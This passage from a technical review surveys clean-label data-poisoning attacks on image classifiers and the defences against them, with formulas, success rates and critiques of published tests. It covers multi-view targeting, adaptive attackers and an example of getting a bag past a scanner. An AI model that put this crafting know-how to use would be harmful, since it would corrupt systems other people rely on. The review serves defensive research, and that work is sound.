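An unknown architecture weakens the attack but doesn't reliably stop it. At a bound of 16 and a budget of 1%, success against architectures the attacker did not use ranges from 10% to 80%, depending mostly on the surrogate. At a bound of 8, it was about 20% on VGG11 with the better attack. The two tests on Google's service suggest that attacks on truly unknown systems probably succeed less often than most of these figures. Many tests still give the attacker knowledge of the victim's model. In 2026, for example, Han and colleagues gave their gradient-matching attacker the victim's architecture and training procedure,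 and gave their attackers on fine-tuned models the victim's pretrained network.

### Another picture of the same object

Someone trying to get a bag past a scanner cannot control how it will lie on the belt. The attacks described so far need the exact picture the classifier will see. With frozen features, the attacker places the poisons around that picture's point in feature space, but a second photograph of the bag maps to a different point. With gradient matching, the poisons imitate the gradient of the one mislabelled picture, but a second photograph has a different gradient.

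Aghakhani and colleagues answered with more photographs. They replaced the target's position in feature space with the average over $n$ pictures of the same object, and moved the poisons until

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}f(p_j)\approx\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}f(x^t_i),$$

where $p_1,\dots,p_k$ are the poisons and $x^t_1,\dots,x^t_n$ are the known views. They tested this on a collection of photographs of 20 cars that turn through a full circle, with one picture every three or four degrees. They kept only the 14 cars that clean networks recognised more than 90% of the time, which made the test harder for the attacker. They also chose "frog" as the wrong label, because clean networks already tended to mistake the cars for ships.

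With frozen features, poisons made from five evenly spaced views of the target had a 49.56% success rate on views the attacker had not used. That was over 16 points better than poisons made from one view, with five poisons in both cases. The single-view rate must therefore have been about a third, so poisons made for one photograph do work on some others. Because the five views are 72 degrees apart, an unseen view can be up to 36 degrees from the nearest known one. When the victim trained every layer, the extra views added 12 points. The perturbation bound was a loose 25.5 throughout.

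Chen and colleagues took the idea to victims that train from scratch. The attacker has ten views of a car from the same collection, matches the poisons to their average gradient, and retrains the surrogate on the poisoned data several times during crafting. The rest of the photographs, about 90 per car, serve as the test. They also changed what the attacker minimises. If $g$ is the average gradient of the mislabelled views and $p$ is the poisons' gradient, the new objective is

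$$\lVert p-g\rVert^2\,\big(1-\cos(p,g)\big).$$

The second factor is ordinary gradient matching, which compares only the directions of the gradients. The first adds a penalty for a difference in length. A mislabelled car has a large loss and so a long gradient, while correctly labelled poisons that the network already fits have short gradients, and matching direction alone does not lengthen them.

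The two-weight example shows why the length of the poisons' gradient should matter for unseen views. Suppose the known views' gradient is $g=(3,4)$ and the poisons' gradient is $(0.8,0.6)$, which gives a cosine of 0.96. An unseen view with gradient $(4,2)$ has a dot product of 4.4 with the poisons' gradient, so one update at a learning rate of 0.01 lowers the attacker's loss on that view by about 0.044. If the attacker lengthens the poisons' gradient to $(4,3)$, the cosine stays the same, but the dot product rises to 22 and the loss falls by about 0.22. For an unseen view with gradient $(-3,1)$, the dot product is negative, so the update raises the attacker's loss, and the longer gradient raises it five times as much.

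Chen and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the gradients of two sets of poisons point in the same direction, at cosine $c$ with $g$, the longer gradient is better for the attacker on every picture whose own gradient lies within $c\lVert g\rVert$ of $g$. In the example that distance is 4.8, and the view that gains is 2.2 from $g$ while the one that loses is 6.7 from it. The proof covers one small update at one setting of the weights, so it explains why the change might help but not how much it will.

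The table shows attack success on unseen views when the surrogate and victim are the same type. The CIFAR-10 tests used a budget of 1% and a bound of 16. The ImageNet test used 100 classes, a budget of 0.5% (about 640 pictures, or half of one class) and a bound of 8.

| Victim | Direction only | Distance only | Distance times direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 30.4% | 75.4% | 76.5% |
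| VGG11, CIFAR-10 | 75.2% | 77.3% | 84.4% |
| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-10 | 67.0% | 68.1% | 81.9% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 82.4% | 87.3% | 90.1% |
| ResNet-18, 100 ImageNet classes | 48.4% | 16.5% | 56.2% |

Clean networks gave the attacker's label at most 1.11% of the time. On three of the four CIFAR-10 networks, ordinary gradient matching did well once it had ten views, so the extra photographs account for more of the success than the new objective does. Targeting several views of one car evidently helps the attack on each view, which was not true of the unrelated pictures that Geiping and colleagues targeted together.

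On ResNet-18, the 90% success on unseen views matches what Geiping and colleagues reached on exact target images at the same budget and bound, so ten photographs appear to recover all the success lost when the photograph changes. The comparison somewhat favors the attack, because the cars come from a different collection than the training pictures, and networks may classify them less confidently. The test is also fairly easy, because if the ten views are evenly spaced, no test picture is more than about 18 degrees from a known one, and the background changes only moderately.

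For a harder test, Chen and colleagues photographed a cup, a computer mouse, a tripod, a laptop and a keyboard from many angles in two scenes, and gave the attacker ten pictures from each scene. With the ImageNet settings, the attack succeeded on 54.92% of the remaining pictures. Those pictures came from the same two scenes, so the result doesn't cover an object in a new scene. Another test used a looser target, a whole species of bird, with 20 photographs known to the attacker and other birds of that species as the test images. On a ResNet-18, the new objective reached 71.2%, against 59.9% for direction alone.

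An attacker can't easily replace missing photographs of the target with altered copies of existing ones. When Chen and colleagues applied random crops and flips to the target pictures during crafting, the attack succeeded less often. They think part of the poisons' effect then goes to variations that never occur in real photographs. So augmentation during crafting, which helps the attack survive the victim's augmentation, does not help with a new camera angle.

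The poison budget matters less than the number of views of the target and the perturbation bound. Chen and colleagues report decent success with as little as 0.2% of CIFAR-10, or 100 poisons, but only at bounds of 8 or more. In practice, the attacker needs photographs that resemble the images the victim's system will classify. These are easy to get for a car on a public street. For a bag in a luggage scanner, the attacker would need images from a similar scanner, taken at a range of angles.

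## How far defences raise the cost, and what they cost the defender

The victims discussed so far trained in the ordinary way. A victim who suspects poisoning can remove doubtful pictures, or train so that a few pictures have less influence. The defender doesn't know the target image, so these defences act on the whole training set, unlike Xu and colleagues' suggestion of guarding the most vulnerable pictures first. Most tests fix the poison budget, usually at 1%, and report how far attack success falls, so we learn little about how many extra poisons would restore it. Many tests also use attackers who don't know about the defence, which may make it look stronger than it is.

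### Pictures with the wrong neighbours

Feature collision places a poisoned frog picture among the airplanes in feature space, where its label stands out. *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (Peri, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) proposes a filter based on this mismatch. The victim compares each training picture's label with the labels of its $k$ nearest neighbours in feature space, and removes the picture if its label is not the most common one among them.

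Suppose five poisoned ships surround a frog and $k = 11$. Of the 11 pictures nearest to any one of the ships, at most four are other poisons, and the rest are probably genuine frogs. The most common label is "frog", so the filter removes the ship. In general, $k$ should be more than twice the number of poisons. The victim doesn't know that number, so Peri and colleagues recommend a $k$ between one and two times the class size.

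The filter caught 799 of 800 feature-collision poisons and discarded 0.6% of the clean pictures. It caught all 510 convex polytope poisons and discarded 4.3% of the clean pictures. No attack succeeded after filtering, and accuracy hardly changed.

The filter works only if there are enough genuine frogs. Aghakhani and colleagues found that the poisons mostly pass it when they outnumber the clean pictures of the target's class, because each poison's neighbours are then mainly other poisons. In one test, the filter had to compare each picture with more than 150 neighbours to stop the attack completely, and it then discarded over 70 pictures, 45 of them clean. With 50 pictures per class, the filter therefore raises the number of poisons the attacker needs from about five to more than 50.

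*Have You Poisoned My Data?* (De Gaspari, Hitaj and Mancini, 2024) tested attacks that poisoned 14% of a 500-picture fine-tuning set, so that about 70 poisoned ships outnumbered 50 frogs. The perturbation bounds ranged from 10 to 30. Of the attacks that had worked without a defence, the neighbour filter let through 8% of those using feature collision, 48% of those using gradient matching and 66% of those using bullseye polytope.

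Their own filter compares each picture with class averages at every depth of the frozen network. The distance between picture $x$ and class $y$ is

$$d(x,y)=\sum_{l}\gamma_l\Big[\beta\,D\big(\mu_l(x),\mu_l(y)\big)+(1-\beta)\,D\big(\sigma^2_l(x),\sigma^2_l(y)\big)\Big],$$

where $\mu_l$ and $\sigma^2_l$ are the mean and variance of the numbers reaching the $l$-th batch-normalization layer, taken over one picture or over everything with label $y$. $D$ is one minus the cosine, and $\gamma_l$ and $\beta$ are weights. The victim removes any picture whose nearest class differs from its label. Extra poisoned ships can't crowd out the frogs here, because none of them carries the label "frog" and the frog averages stay clean.

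With this filter, 3% to 4% of the attacks succeeded, and accuracy was 89.6%, the same as with clean data. The result held when the network was pretrained on a different dataset. But the method needs a pretrained network, so it doesn't help a victim who trains from scratch. All the tests used frogs and ships, and the attackers used standard attacks that weren't adapted to evade the filter.

### A few poisons do most of the work

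Gradient-matching poisons are much harder for a feature-space filter to detect, because they can pull the weights in the required direction while their features lie among those of clean pictures from the same class. Geiping and colleagues poisoned 4% of CIFAR-10, or 2,000 of the 5,000 pictures in one class, and ran an outlier filter that discarded 500 pictures from that class. The filter caught 248 poisons on average, compared with the 200 that random removal would have caught.

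Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, looked at gradients instead. They tried different subsets of a set of 500 poisons to find the smallest that could make the attack succeed alone. For gradient matching against a model trained from scratch, the smallest subset found had about 40 poisons (8%). For bullseye polytope with frozen features, it had about 90% of the poisons. Nobody can try every subset, so the true minimum could be lower.

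The proposed explanation is that few pictures can reach the target's gradient within the perturbation bound. Matching a gradient with millions of entries is much harder than matching a short list of frozen features.

In a 1% attack on a model trained from scratch, only about 40 of the 500 poisons may be effective, or 0.08% of the training set. The attacker still has to place all 500 unless there is a way to tell beforehand which 40 will work. An attacker who could choose better starting pictures would need far fewer poisons, which may be why the pictures Souri and colleagues generated worked in such small numbers. The defender also benefits, because only those 40 need to be caught.

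Yang and colleagues found that effective poisons become isolated during training. Each starts from a different dog and moves toward the target's gradient along its own path, so it ends up unlike both the other dogs and the other poisons. Ineffective poisons stay in larger groups. After a warm-up, the victim repeatedly selects a share of each class as representatives (10% in the mildest version), assigns every picture to the representative with the most similar gradient, and drops any representative with no other picture assigned to it.

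On the benchmark's 100 cases, with 500 poisons and a bound of 8, this defence cut gradient matching's success from 45% to 2.3%. Accuracy fell from 94.95% to 92.50%, and training took 110 minutes instead of 78. The strictest setting cut success to 0.7% but lowered accuracy by almost eight points. Yang and colleagues also found that gradient matching succeeded in 25% of cases after 40 passes through the data and 45% after 200, while He and colleagues reported the opposite trend at a looser bound. Defences that look effective after a short training run may therefore look less effective after a long one.

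The method reduces accuracy sharply when the fine-tuning set is small. Yang and colleagues saw no loss of accuracy with frozen features, but their victim fine-tuned on all 50,000 pictures. When De Gaspari and colleagues ran it on 500 pictures, it stopped every attack but cut accuracy from 89% to between 70% and 74% at the milder settings. At the strictest setting, accuracy fell below 33%. With only 50 pictures per class, the model probably needs the isolated ones that the method removes.

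Yang and colleagues only argue that an attacker who knows the defence would struggle. The attacker would need effective poisons with gradients similar enough to form their own group, and Yang and colleagues expect crafting these to take a prohibitive amount of computation. They leave the choice of better starting pictures to future work.

### Giving each picture less influence

Differentially private training limits how much the model can learn from a few examples by shortening long gradients and adding random noise at each update. Geiping and colleagues found that using it to reduce the success rate of gradient matching below 15% lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by more than 20 points. For most victims that is worse than the attack, because the defence protects one picture but makes the model mislabel an extra one in five.

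The protection also shrinks when the attacker knows about it and, like Geiping and colleagues' informed attacker, adds the same kind of noise while crafting the poisons. *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff* (Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues, 2020) compared private training with augmentations that combine or erase parts of pictures, including mixup, cutout, CutMix, which pastes a patch of one picture onto another, and MaxUp, which trains on whichever of several altered copies the model finds hardest. The attack was gradient matching with a budget of 1% and a bound of 16.

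| Victim's training | Attacker unaware | Attacker informed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crops and flips only | 90% | 90% | 92.08% |
| Private training, little noise | 77% | 86% | 91.33% |
| Private training, more noise | 1% | 40% | 81.62% |
| Mixup, two pictures | 45% | 72% | 91.50% |
| Mixup, four pictures | 5% | 55% | 87.45% |
| CutMix | 75% | 60% | 91.62% |
| Cutout | 60% | 81.25% | 91.64% |
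| MaxUp with cutout | 5% | 20% | 86.05% |

An informed attacker can also use the ordinary attack if it works better, so each defence should be judged by the higher of the two success rates. By that standard, the attack still succeeded at least 72% of the time against every augmentation that kept accuracy above 91%. Four-way mixup and MaxUp protected better but lowered accuracy by about five and six points, respectively. The title's claim of no accuracy trade-off therefore holds only for modest protection, at least in these tests of 20 runs per setting.

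Even these attackers may have been too weak. They trained their surrogate with the victim's augmentation but did not apply it to the poisons while crafting them. For gradient matching, applying it during crafting recovered most of the attack success lost to crops and flips.

Liu, Yang and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise*, add noise to the pictures themselves. An effective poison depends on a very exact arrangement of pixels, and a small shift changes its gradient. After five passes, the victim computes one fixed change $u$ for each picture by minimising

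$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(x+u)\,\Vert\,\pi(x)\big)-\lambda\lVert u\rVert ,$$

where $\pi(x)$ is the list of probabilities the model gives to the labels, KL measures how far two such lists differ, and no pixel may move by more than 16. The result is the largest change that barely affects the prediction. The victim then adds fresh random noise at every pass.

Liu and colleagues, who devised the dropping method, compared defences against gradient matching on 20 poisoned copies of CIFAR-10, with a budget of 1%, a bound of 16 and 80 passes.

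| Defence | Attack success | Accuracy | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 93.50% | not given |
| Neighbour filter | 75% | 93.72% | 2 h 55 min |
| Private training | 5% | 75.70% | 38 min |
| Dropping isolated pictures | 0% | 90.04% | 48 min |
| Training on home-made poisons | 0% | 91.29% | 4 h 30 min |
| Fixed and random noise | 0% | 91.52% | 37 min |

Zero successes in 20 trials leaves some doubt. An attack that succeeds 10% of the time would fail all 20 trials about one time in eight. The computed noise seems to matter less than the method's name suggests, since plain uniform noise of up to 32 per pixel also gave 0% attack success and 91.61% accuracy.

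The noise did much worse with frozen features. It cut Bullseye Polytope's success rate only from 100% to 35%, and it lowered accuracy from 92% to 79%.

An informed attacker doesn't have to try every possible noise pattern, so Liu and colleagues' argument that the number of patterns makes the task hopeless isn't convincing. An attacker crafting poisons through random crops draws only a few crops at each step, and Geiping and colleagues' attack on private training redraws its noise in the same way. Independent noise on every pixel may well be harder to average out than crops, but only an experiment can settle that. Liu and colleagues tested adaptation on a backdoor attack, where it raised success from 21.5% to about 31%, a difference within the margin of error, but they did not test it on gradient matching.

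*What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method in the table that trains on home-made poisons. The victim crafts poisons during training and adds them to the batches, which makes the network less sensitive to them. Geiping and colleagues report that the method withstands adaptive attacks and loses less accuracy than private training. In Yang and colleagues' tests at a bound of 8, it cut the attack's success rate from 25% to 1% and lowered accuracy by about two points, but training took eight times as long.

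### Starting from two known poisons

The newest filter, from October 2026, assumes that the defender has already found a few poisons. In Han and colleagues' method, SAGE, an expert verifies 22 pictures from the training set: two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two poisons. A network trained on CIFAR-100 then measures how similar every other picture is to those 22. The estimated probability that picture $i$ is a poison is

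$$\hat g_i=\frac{\sum_{j}e^{\tau s_{ij}}\,g_j}{\sum_{j}e^{\tau s_{ij}}},$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity between picture $i$ and verified picture $j$, $g_j$ is 1 for a poison and 0 for a clean picture, and $\tau$ sets how strongly the closest pictures dominate. The victim removes everything that scores at least 0.5.

With $\tau=13$, close to a value that Han and colleagues report, consider a picture with similarity 0.9 to both poisons and 0.6 to all 20 clean pictures. Each poison weighs $e^{13\times0.3}\approx49$ times as much as a clean picture, so the score is $98/(98+20)\approx0.83$ and the defence removes the picture. With a similarity gap of 0.1 instead of 0.3, the score would be about 0.27 and the defence would keep it.

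On CIFAR-10, with perturbation bounds from 8 to 22, SAGE removed at least 480 of 500 poisons on average, and fewer than 1,000 images in total. With frozen features, it reduced bullseye polytope's success rate from 95–100% to zero, while accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. Feature collision's success rate also fell to zero, from a range of 15–35%. Gradient matching's fell from 75–100% to at most 5%.

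In the gradient-matching tests, accuracy dropped from about 95% to 90% with SAGE, although it had removed less than 2% of the pictures. Accuracy dropped just as much with the neighbour filter, which removed only 205 to 242 of the 50,000 pictures. Removing so few pictures can hardly explain a five-point drop. The more likely cause is that the defended models trained under a different recipe from the undefended ones. That difference alone could have weakened the attack.

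The neighbour filter's results also suggest that the training recipe may explain some of the drop. Here the filter cut gradient matching's success rate to between 5% and 10%, though it caught only 19 to 56 of the 500 poisons on average. Liu and colleagues found that it made no difference, and Yang and colleagues found that it lowered success from 25% to 21%. The filter may instead have caught the few poisons that mattered, or used a better $k$. Training an undefended model with the same recipe as the defended ones would show how much of the drop is due to the filters.

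In the same tests, the dropping method still held gradient matching to 10% or less, but it discarded about 20,000 pictures, or 40% of the data, and accuracy fell to 88%. Fewer than 60 of those pictures were poisons, whereas discarding the same number at random would have removed about 200. This fits Yang and colleagues' account that ineffective poisons stay in groups and only the 40 or so effective ones are isolated. On TinyImageNet, bullseye polytope succeeded in 30% of trials (six of 20) with or without the dropping method, and in 10% (two of 20) with SAGE. By contrast, in Yang and colleagues' tests on ten data sets, the dropping method had cut the attack's success rate from 40% to zero. Han and colleagues did not retest the noise defence or training on home-made poisons, so the 2022 comparison is still the better guide to those.

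Most of the effort in SAGE goes into finding the two poisons. An expert who inspects pictures at random and never misses a poison would have to check about 200 pictures to find two at a budget of 1%, and 2,000 at 0.1%. For the 50 generated poisons that worked on ImageNet, the expert would have to check about 50,000. The expert would also have to do far better than the professional annotators, who missed most such poisons. SAGE suits a victim cleaning up after a known attack better than one trying to prevent the first.

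Han and colleagues discuss informed attackers but leave the tests to future work. They point out that an attacker doesn't know which pictures the expert will verify. They worry most about an attack that doesn't require this knowledge, in which the attacker makes the poisons less alike so that knowing two of them reveals little about the other 498. The tradeoff for the attacker is that each poison may work less well.
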